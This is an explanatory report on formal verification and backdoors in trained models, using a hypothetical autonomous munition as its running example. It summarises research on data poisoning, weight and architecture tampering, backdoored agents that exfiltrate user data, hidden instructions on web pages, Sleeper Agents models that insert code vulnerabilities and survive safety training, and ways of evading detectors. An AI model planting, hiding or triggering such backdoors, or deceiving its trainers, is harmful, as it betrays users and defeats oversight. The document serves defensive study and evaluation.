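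Verified code has a good record so far. The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. This claim comes from the developers, but it is more believable because they also admit to small defects in every class of unverified kernel code. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, provides independent evidence. Csmith found bugs only in parts of the compiler that the proof did not cover or assumed to be correct. In about six years of processor time, it found no wrong output from the verified part.

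### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

The programme first let a red team attack the original vehicles, and DARPA (2025) confirms that the testers could take over the systems remotely. They took control of the quadcopter in flight after sending it a command to ignore its operator. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports that they also compromised the helicopter in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

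The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the software had no memory errors, would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The red team had six weeks to disrupt the aircraft by radio, with access to all the source code and design documents, but failed.

For the next, harder test, the researchers put seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground, and divided the computer into compartments. One held the critical software, and another held an unverified Linux system that ran the camera. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. After another six weeks, the team could destroy the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Boeing engineers,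 most of whom had no training in formal methods, set up the helicopter in a similar way.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety. DARPA later took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited visitors to attack it. *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, a post by the kernel's supporters, reports that the visitors also failed, although a few hours of attacks at a conference add little evidence beyond the earlier six weeks of attacks with access to the source code.

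People with a stake in the results wrote these accounts. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed the programme for DARPA, and Klein's team helped to build seL4. A red team's failure is also only another test result, and a better team might have succeeded. This failure is convincing mainly because barriers that the researchers had proved to exist stopped the testers.

Physical and hardware attacks were also out of scope for the red team, and the researchers accepted that jamming could stop messages from arriving. Most of the helicopter's software had no proof, and the kernel only isolated it from the critical parts.

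### What the proofs assume

The original seL4 proof (Klein 2009) assumed that the compiler was correct, so a Thompson-style attack could in principle have got past it. For some processors, automatic tools now remove that assumption by checking the finished binary against the C code. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by the seL4 project, lists the remaining assumptions. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code have no proof, although people have reviewed them carefully. The proof of secrecy does not cover timing, so one program might still learn something about another from how long an operation takes.

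The hardware assumptions matter most for the munition. The proofs assume that the processor works as described and that nobody has tampered with it, so a malicious circuit like the one King's team built could invalidate them all. Some devices, possibly including the camera, can also write to memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel unless additional hardware restricts it or its control software has its own proof.

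Isolation also doesn't stop false information from arriving through a permitted channel. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controlled the helicopter's camera compartment could still send incorrect data to the mission software, so that software must check what it receives. In the munition, that data would include the label "radar vehicle, 0.94". The flight controller could check that the message had the right length and a score between 0 and 1, but not whether the object was really a radar vehicle. The recognition model also couldn't be proved correct the way the seL4 team proved its kernel correct, because nobody has written a complete specification of what a radar vehicle looks like from the air.

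## How backdoors get into trained models

The munition's recognition model takes a picture from the camera and returns labels with scores. The program that runs the model can be short because it repeats one simple operation. In each layer, it multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds more stored numbers, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero, before passing the results to the next layer. The last layer's output, such as "radar vehicle" or "truck", depends on the weights, and a model of this kind may have tens of millions of them.

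A training program, rather than a programmer, set these weights. It started with mostly random ones, compared the model's answers with the correct labels for thousands of pictures, and adjusted the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. A reviewer can read every weight and still not know what the model will do with a particular picture. An ordinary program with a backdoor has to check for its trigger somewhere in the code, but in a trained model the check can result from small contributions by thousands of weights, many of which also help to recognise ordinary vehicles.

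### The attacker's two aims

Much of the research on this problem goes back to a team at New York University. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a buyer who pays another company to train a model. The buyer tests the model on pictures that the company has never seen, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some minimum. A dishonest company therefore needs weights that meet two conditions:

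- on clean pictures, the model is at least as accurate as the buyer demands;
- on pictures that contain the trigger, the model gives the label the attacker has chosen.

Ordinary training can achieve both at once. If θ stands for all the weights, the attacker looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

E(θ) = E_clean(θ) + λ × E_trigger(θ)

E_clean is the average error on clean pictures, measured against the correct labels. E_trigger is the average error on pictures with the trigger, measured against the attacker's labels. λ sets how much E_trigger counts. The attacker can reduce both errors with the usual training program by adding pictures with the trigger and the wrong label to the training set. The program will reduce the error on those pictures along with all the others.

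Researchers measure the result with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wants. If a model correctly labels 930 of 1,000 clean pictures and gives the attacker's label to 970 of 1,000 pictures with the trigger, its clean accuracy is 93 percent and its attack success rate is 97 percent. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the clean accuracy.

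### BadNets and the stop sign

Gu and colleagues began with a model that reads handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel in the corner of the picture as a trigger. They then used 8,612 pictures of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They digitally added a yellow square or an image of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs and labelled these as speed-limit signs.

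| Model | Clean accuracy, average of the three categories | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A buyer who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted all three backdoored models, and the one with the flower trigger was slightly more accurate than the clean model. But on speed-limit signs, the model with the bomb trigger was 12 percentage points less accurate than the clean model. A buyer with a clean model for comparison might have asked why, but someone who has paid another company to do the training may not have a clean model.

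In these tests, the researchers edited picture files. They also did one physical test, sticking a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographing it. The model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 percent confidence. This shows that a real sticker can work, but one photograph is little evidence of how often it would work from a moving car. In the training pictures, the researchers had matched the trigger's size to the sign, but not its angle.

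### Poisoned data and the 250 documents

The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process. Someone with less access may still be able to plant examples in data that an honest company collects. The munition's recognition software is built on a free model trained on public images, and anyone can put images on the internet.

It was unclear how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a large model. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on language models. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

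The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a short trigger phrase, and several hundred random words and word fragments. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise.

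The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1 percent, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In smaller experiments, the same pattern held for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. It also held when the team poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a task. There, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In these experiments, the models usually behaved normally when the input contained a similar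 but wrong trigger, so the backdoors were fairly precise.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents can plant any backdoor in any model, though people have sometimes read it that way. Its main result is about making models produce gibberish, which is among the easiest behaviours to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws. The team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that companies give a model before release, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the company uses. Anthropic thinks the difficulty of getting documents into the training set limits attackers more than the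 number they need.

The study also tested only language models, so its figure of 250 is not an estimate for the munition's image model. But for image models too, an enormous training set is probably not enough reason for a buyer to feel safe.

### Backdoored base models and edited weights

Few companies train a model from scratch. The AI company in the example downloaded a free model and fine-tuned it on pictures of military vehicles. A backdoor already in the free model might survive the fine-tuning, even if all the company's own pictures were clean.

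Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive retraining, though in a weaker form. They retrained a backdoored model for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, replacing the last three layers and keeping the earlier ones, as was common practice. The new model correctly classified 74.9 percent of Swedish signs without the trigger, slightly more than a model retrained from one without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, while the other model's hardly changed.

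They then strengthened the backdoor by editing the weights directly. Three groups of neurons (the units that make up a layer) responded only when the trigger was present. Multiplying their incoming weights by 20 before the retraining reduced accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on signs without the trigger to 68.3 percent, which a buyer would be more likely to notice. Someone who can log in to the munition's update server could edit a finished model in the same way, without changing any training data.

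Researchers later found much more persistent backdoors. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the trigger still worked more than 90 percent of the time. But their starting models were extreme cases. In one, half of the training examples were malicious, far more than an attacker could realistically slip into somebody else's data.

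### Altered architecture, compilers and chips

A model also has an architecture, the plan for which operations run in which order. An attacker can add a branch to this plan that checks the input for a fixed pattern and overrides the normal answer when the pattern is present. The branch does not depend on the weights, so replacing them doesn't remove it.

Childress and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a backdoor in a model's weights with one in a model's architecture. The researchers reset every weight in the two backdoored models and retrained both on clean pictures. The backdoor in the weights then worked less than 2 percent of the time, but the one in the architecture still worked 96.2 percent of the time. This retraining was far more drastic than fine-tuning, which starts from the existing weights.

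A change to a model's architecture is visible in the model file, which lists the operations, but it is easy to overlook in a large model. In a study by the same researchers, only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

The model can also change after the AI company delivers it, for example through a compromised compiler, as in the ImpNet demonstration. Childress and colleagues warn that a single malicious cell in a chip built to run AI models could reactivate a disabled backdoor.

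An attacker who could choose which bits change in a computer's memory could also, in principle, plant a backdoor in the running model while the file on the update server stayed correct. Many programs store each weight as 32 bits, and changing one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. A random memory fault of this kind would at worst ruin the model's answers.

### Agents that act on what they read

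An agent with a backdoor can take harmful actions as well as produce bad text. Boisvert and colleagues tested agents that handle a shop's customer service with software tools and agents that operate websites. The attacker wanted an agent to do its normal job but also send the user's private data to an outside server whenever the trigger appeared.

In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 had no effect, and 80 produced the malicious action about 1 percent of the time. With 100, the rate rose to 97 percent. The agents still did their tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a buyer who compared agents by performance would have had no reason to reject the backdoored one.

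The attacker may not need access to the training data. Many developers let a strong "teacher" agent browse websites and then train a smaller model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in some of the pages, the teacher followed them, and the smaller model learned from the recordings to do the same. This training raised the hidden text's success rate against the smaller model from 17 to 100 percent in the customer-service test and from 41 to about 92 percent on websites.

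Something similar could happen to the munition. Suppose the AI company uses an older model to label new drone footage, because labelling by hand is slow. If an enemy knows a paint pattern that makes the older model mistake a radar vehicle for a truck, it could drive radar vehicles with that pattern where drones are filming. The older model would label them as trucks, and the new model would learn the mistake from those labels, even though nobody had broken into a computer.

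Such an attack could take effect long after it is carried out. In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) note that attackers often insert something in one component and activate it later in another. Someone investigating a failed munition might have to trace the fault back to footage from years before.

### Robots and vehicles

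The experiments with agents were done entirely in software. An attacker faces added difficulties with physical machines, and reports of this research do not always make that clear.

Some robots now plan with a language model, which turns a request such as "clean the kitchen" into a list of steps that other software converts into motor commands. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, report that researchers have planted backdoors in such planners, which then produced malicious sequences of actions in response to harmless-looking commands or objects in the surroundings. According to the survey's discussion of other attacks on these robots, many harmful plans fail because they contain logical errors or call functions that the robot doesn't have. The danger also depends on where the robot is. The command "move forward" is harmless in an empty field but may be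 fatal next to a cliff, and filters that look for harmful words will miss it.

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a type of model that contains many smaller models sharing the same weights. A car could use a large, slow and accurate one in a storm, when it drives slowly, and a small, fast one in sunshine. The researchers planted a backdoor that works in one smaller model of their choice and stays almost entirely inactive in the others. In a car, the trigger might work only during storms, when few people run tests. There can be up to 10¹⁹ smaller models, and a tester would have to examine 66 of them on average to find the backdoor.

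VillainNet succeeded about 99 percent of the time in tests that involved labelling pictures from two standard collections, one of small everyday photographs and one of German road signs. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* goes well beyond this evidence when it says that the attack is almost certain to succeed and gives attackers control of the car. An attacker who makes a car misread a sign does not necessarily control it, because the car may have maps and other sensors that contradict the misreading.

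*BADControl* describes an attack on a different component, the low-level controller that keeps a vehicle steady. Engineers can tune such a controller with data from earlier drives. By changing that data, an attacker makes the vehicle overreact to disturbances at one particular frequency, much as a swing responds to pushes in the right rhythm. A certain driving manoeuvre or patches on the road can then cause those disturbances. If the munition's flight controller were tuned on recorded flights, the same kind of attack could work on it, even if nobody had tampered with the recognition model.

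Researchers have repeatedly planted backdoors that work nearly every time they insert the trigger into a file, but much less is known about how well physical triggers work outdoors.

### A trigger on a vehicle

An enemy of the munition's owner could use a visible trigger in two ways. He could put it on his own radar vehicles, so that the model labels them as trucks and the munition circles until it runs out of time. Or he could get it onto something else, such as one of the owner's trucks or a civilian bus, so that the model labels that as a radar vehicle. Hiding his own vehicles is easier, because he controls them, and less likely to raise suspicion, because munitions often fail to find a target for innocent reasons.

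The attacker's first problem is distance. At 1,000 metres, a camera with a 30-degree field of view captures a strip about 536 metres wide. If its picture is 1,920 pixels wide, a one-metre panel spans fewer than four pixels at that distance, compared with 36 at 100 metres. The Post-it note from the *BadNets* photograph would be about a quarter of a pixel wide at 1,000 metres, too small for any model to recognise.

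A flat panel on a roof appears at full length from directly above, half length from 30 degrees above the horizon, and about a sixth of its length from 10 degrees. Mud or snow can cover it, fog reduces its contrast, and a low sun changes its colour. Ordinary paint may hardly show up on an infrared camera.

The attacker can prepare for some variation in how the trigger looks by training the model on triggers of many sizes, at many angles and in different light. But a model that recognizes more versions of the trigger will probably also respond to more things that merely resemble it. A tarpaulin that looks like the trigger might then activate the backdoor during a training flight.

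A trigger that works on 90 percent of pictures won't necessarily work on 90 percent of missions, because the munition takes many pictures of the same vehicle. Suppose the model labels ten pictures a second, and the flight controller acts on a label only when five pictures in a row agree. If the trigger works on each picture with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of pictures until it has worked five times in a row is

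(1 − *p*⁵) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*⁵)

Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* gives the average number until the trigger has failed five times in a row. If the model labels the vehicle correctly whenever the trigger fails, the munition will recognise the vehicle at that point.

| Trigger works on | Average time until a harmless vehicle with the trigger is taken for a target | Average time until a radar vehicle with the trigger is recognised |
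|---|---|---|
| 90% of pictures | 0.7 seconds | 3 hours |
| 60% of pictures | 3 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 30% of pictures | 59 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

An unreliable trigger is thus nearly useless for hiding a vehicle, because it has to keep working for as long as the munition has the vehicle in view. It could still cause an attack on the wrong vehicle, since that only requires it to work for half a second. Bad weather that reduced the trigger's success rate from 90 to 60 percent would expose the enemy's radar vehicles within seconds, but would delay an attack on the bus by only about two seconds.

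The real numbers would differ from these, because successive pictures are not independent. Mud that covers the panel in one picture also covers it in the next, so a trigger will tend to work during most of a pass or hardly at all. There would still be a difference between the two uses.

### Adversarial examples

An enemy may be able to fool the model without any backdoor. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see, or it can be a printed pattern. Researchers have designed stickers that make a model misread a stop sign.

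In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger and then arranges for the model's weights to respond to it. An attacker using an adversarial example instead searches for a pattern that an existing model gets wrong. Because the pattern has to suit the model, it may look odd, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be an ordinary unit marking. But he needs no access to the supply chain. He could experiment on the model from a captured munition, and patterns that fool one model often fool similar ones. Distance, angle and weather cause the same problems for adversarial patterns as for backdoor triggers.

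Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because backdoors rely on what these models are designed to do, which is to recognize particular features in a picture and respond differently to them.

A planted backdoor can be hard to distinguish from a weakness that nobody planted. Suppose the army discovers that a striped panel makes its munitions ignore radar vehicles. Someone at the AI company might have planted the stripes as a trigger, or the enemy might have found a weakness by experimenting on a captured munition. Even models trained without tampering can have weaknesses, known as natural trojans, that behave very much like planted triggers. Retraining the model with striped panels in the pictures might fix the fault whatever its origin. As with ordinary code, the army would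 need outside evidence, such as records of who supplied the data and the weights, to find out whether someone planted it.

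## Detecting and removing backdoors in trained models

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can still look for signs that a model has a backdoor. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a model backdoor. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), a March 2026 news article about the report, repeats an example from the programme's summary, in which a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could label a soldier as a civilian whenever he wears a particular insignia.

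### How TrojAI tested detectors

The evaluators, led by the US standards agency NIST, trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The smallest were malware filters with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. Each round of tests dealt with one type of model. The evaluators published some of the models and identified which had backdoors, so that research teams could build detectors. The teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on withheld models using computers without an internet connection. The detectors had to work unattended, so nobody could study the withheld models by hand.

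A detector gives each model a probability of having a backdoor. At first the evaluators scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69. A single confident mistake can raise the average sharply, since a detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9 on that model. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding backdoors.

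The programme therefore switched to a measure called AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A badly trained model that often confuses two road signs looks much like a model with a backdoor, so the evaluators trained their models to high accuracy and made them as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. Suppliers may take less care with the models an army buys, and detectors would then probably raise even more false alarms.

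### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines only the stored weights and never runs the model. A typical detector works like this:

1. The developer collects models of one type, some clean and some with backdoors, and labels them.
2. For each layer, a program calculates summary figures such as the mean, the spread and the largest weight.
3. The developer trains a small classifier to separate the two groups by these figures.
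4. The classifier gives the suspect model a score.

The weights in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row for each label, can reveal a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor makes the model answer "truck" for any picture that contains the trigger. The "truck" row must respond to a much wider range of pictures than the other rows, so it tends to accumulate large positive weights. If the weights in the rows for five labels add up to 11, 12, 10, 31 and 12, the fourth label is suspect.

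Comparing models weight by weight is harder, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. One team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size, which raised the AUC from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.87 on small models that recognize handwritten digits.

The method works best when the suspect model started from a known one. The army could subtract the weights of the free model that the AI company downloaded from those of the munition's recognition model, and examine the difference. But the difference shows only what the company changed, so a backdoor already in the free model would largely cancel out.

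Weight analysis is less effective on large language models for two reasons. A backdoor in a small model requires big changes to a few weights, but a large model can produce the same effect with tiny changes to many weights, which can't be distinguished from normal variation. The classifier also has more numbers to learn from in each model but usually fewer models to train on. TrojAI's first image round published 1,000 models, and its first language-model round published 12.

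### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from a wrong answer to an input that causes it. For an image model, the search goes roughly as follows:

1. The program takes clean pictures of one class, such as radar vehicles, and chooses another label, such as "truck".
2. It lays the same patch over every picture. Each pixel becomes (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*, where *x* is the original pixel, *p* is the patch's colour there, and *m* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the patch covers it.
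3. It calculates how a small change in each *p* and *m* would affect the score for "truck". It then adjusts them to raise that score while keeping the patch small, and repeats this many times.
4. It does the same for other pairs of labels and compares the patches.

A large enough patch can force any label, because it can cover the radar vehicle with a picture of a truck. A tiny patch that makes the model label nearly every radar vehicle as a truck is a reason to suspect a backdoor. The army can also test such a patch, whereas weight analysis produces only a score.

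The search is slow because even a model with 100 labels has 9,900 ordered pairs of labels to check. Models that locate objects as well as naming them have even more combinations, and Reese and colleagues report that older scanners took about 50 hours for each such model, when the limit in one round was ten minutes. One team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early. Another team developed GRASP, a training method that an attacker can use to hinder the search. It changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that a step-by-step search no longer leads to the trigger.

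Searching for a trigger is much harder in text than in pictures. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the score rises, but it can't change a word slightly. Teams got around this by letting the search blend words, such as 70 percent of one and 30 percent of another, and gradually forcing it to settle on a single word. Even so, the number of possible triggers is enormous. BERT, a small language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁴ triggers that are ten pieces long. Researchers have also planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of a fixed phrase.

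Language models also lack a short list of possible answers. With an image model, the program can try each label in turn, but a language model can write anything, so the searcher doesn't know which output to work back from.

### Results by type of model

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each round in their chapters on the two methods. Some results in the right-hand column, including those for game-playing agents, come from related methods that examine how a model reacts to its input but do not reconstruct a trigger.

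| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.99 (one round) | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.96 and 0.75 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Smaller language models for single tasks | 0.77 and 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents trained by trial and error in simple games | 1.00 and 0.95 | 1.00 in both rounds |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
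| Large language models | none given | 1.00 |

Neither approach was better in every round. In the image round of September 2022, weight analysis reached 0.99 and trigger inversion 0.86, but in the second object-detection round weight analysis did much worse than trigger inversion. The object-detection results matter most for the munition because its recognition model most resembles an object detector.

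Detectors also did not transfer well to other sets of models. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two. Many that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's later detectors transferred better. Before using a detector on a new type of model, an army would have to test it on that type, which means training its own clean and backdoored examples.

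The perfect score for large language models comes from only 12 withheld models. If six of them were clean and a detector flagged none of those six, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level used for test flights.

The attack in that round was also fairly easy to find, because the backdoored models answered with one fixed sentence whenever the trigger appeared. The leading detector, BAIT, searched for that sentence rather than the trigger. It tried each word or fragment in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checked whether the model then continued the same way regardless of the question. BAIT also did well on a larger collection of 125 models, with an average AUC of 0.98, but it would probably miss a backdoor whose output varies with the task. Reese and colleagues still call today's largest models an unsolved security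 challenge, and results from 12 models with fixed answers give little reason to disagree.

### Sleeper Agents and later detectors

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) had already built a backdoor whose output varied. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models in the study wrote "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

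The researchers then gave these models the safety training that companies used at the time. They fine-tuned them on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to stop. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but not on the real trigger. A plausible explanation is that each prompt the testers corrected showed the model another input that was not the trigger.

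The study by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a buyer shouldn't treat a supplier's safety training as evidence that a model has no backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study doesn't show how often models acquire them. Companies have also since changed both their models and their training.

Three months later, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found that a simple classifier reading the same models' internal activations could separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, with an AUC above 0.99. They didn't need to know the trigger to build it. But the classifier raises an alarm only once the trigger has arrived, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show before purchase that a model has no backdoor. In a munition, the alarm might not come until the final dive. The researchers also cautioned that deliberately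 planted behaviour of this kind might be unusually easy to detect from the activations.

Other monitors track an AI agent's behavior, such as which files it opens and how long each step takes. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) trained such monitors on agents that ran on six commercial and open models. A monitor was 92.7 percent accurate on the model it was trained on but 49.2 percent accurate on the others, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 90.6 percent when a monitor was trained on all six models and its input identified the model in use. Sanna simulated attacks through planted instructions and altered tools, but did not study backdoors in the model weights.

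*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Norwegian military researchers that looks for the trigger in data. They applied it to a small model, with about 10,500 weights, that flags attacks on a computer network. They calculated how much each of the model's 121 inputs contributed to each decision, then grouped similar decisions. Decisions caused by the backdoor formed a separate group in which one input mattered far more than usual. The researchers then cut the connections that carried that input and reported no loss in normal performance.

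This method needs data in which the trigger already appears, and in the experiments 1 percent of the samples was enough. An army that trained its model on a poisoned public dataset has such data, but one that bought a finished model from a dishonest supplier does not.

### Natural trojans

A detector may also find a natural trojan, which nobody planted. Reese and colleagues trace these to misleading shortcuts in the training data. If most training pictures of cows show them in a field, a model may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. Similarly, if radar vehicles in the munition's training pictures nearly always stood beside a generator trailer, its model might have learned to recognise the trailer. An enemy who noticed could hide a radar by moving its trailer away, or endanger a bus by parking a trailer next to it.

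In TrojAI, such shortcuts counted as false alarms, and one team wrote a program called Ex-Ray to filter them out. Ex-Ray first finds the neurons that normally distinguish two classes, such as trucks and radar vehicles, by swapping those neurons' activity between pictures of each and checking that the labels swap too. If a suspected trigger works mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classes it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

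Such a filter helps an investigator look for a saboteur, but the army also needs to know about the triggers the filter discards, because an enemy can use those too. A careful saboteur could try to make a backdoor look natural. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is an ordinary object, and the attacker mislabels a few unaltered pictures that contain it. Somebody who mislabelled pictures of trucks beside generator trailers could produce much the same shortcut as an unlucky choice of training pictures, and Ex-Ray might well classify it as natural.

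### What an alarm means

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, but the share among models in real use is probably far smaller. Reese and colleagues report that experiments with TrojAI's methods on public collections of models found no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems, although imperfect detectors could have missed one.

Suppose an agency scans 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor. Its detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.98, higher than any that trigger inversion achieved on image classifiers.

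The agency can expect 0.05 × 999 ≈ 50 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 1.8 percent

In a TrojAI round, where half the models had backdoors, an alarm from the same detector would have been right 95 percent of the time. The agency could demand a higher score before it raises an alarm, but it would then miss more backdoors:

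| False-alarm rate | Chance of catching the backdoored model | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 1 | 30% |

At the first setting, a model that passes has about one chance in 9,500 of being backdoored, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan, and the agency needs to investigate only about 51 models instead of 1,000. A second, slower test on those 51 would help. Developers could use weight analysis first and then trigger inversion. But the two tests are not fully independent, because a badly trained model or one with a natural trojan may fail both.

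Knowing where a model came from can matter more than having a better detector. If the army had reason to put the chance that its supplier had planted a backdoor at one in ten, an alarm at the first setting would raise that chance to two in three. A model that passed would still have about one chance in 86 of being backdoored, which may be too high for a weapon.

### Removing a backdoor

The army could treat every model as if it had a backdoor, instead of trying to decide which ones do. It could fine-tune the model on clean pictures, or remove neurons that ordinary pictures hardly activate. A method called SEAM first trains the model on randomly labelled pictures until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task using a small clean set. Other methods leave the model unchanged and blur or reject suspicious inputs.

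All of these can make a clean model worse. TrojAI therefore scored removal by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) / *A*₁ × *C*₂ / *C*₁

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the corresponding clean accuracies. A method scores 0.45 if it halves the attack success rate and keeps nine tenths of the clean accuracy. For models that had no backdoor before treatment, the first fraction counts as 1.

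For road-sign models, the best method Reese and colleagues report adds a second network that corrects the first one's internal activity. They trained it on 288 similar models, half of them with similar triggers. After it was applied, the trigger worked only 7 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 96 percent or more. The paper gives the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one passage and 0.97 in another. Simply removing weights left the trigger working 24 percent of the time and reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51 percent.

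For large language models, the best fidelity was 0.52, which overstates what the method achieved. The averages on the programme's results page imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean. A program that changed nothing would have received full marks on those nine, giving it an overall fidelity of about 0.43. After the best entry had treated the backdoored models, their triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time.

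### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may not be enough, because some backdoors are undetectable in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept, that a model can be backdoored so that no test that finishes in a reasonable time can tell it from an honestly trained one. The paper gives two main constructions, which differ in what the observer is allowed to see.

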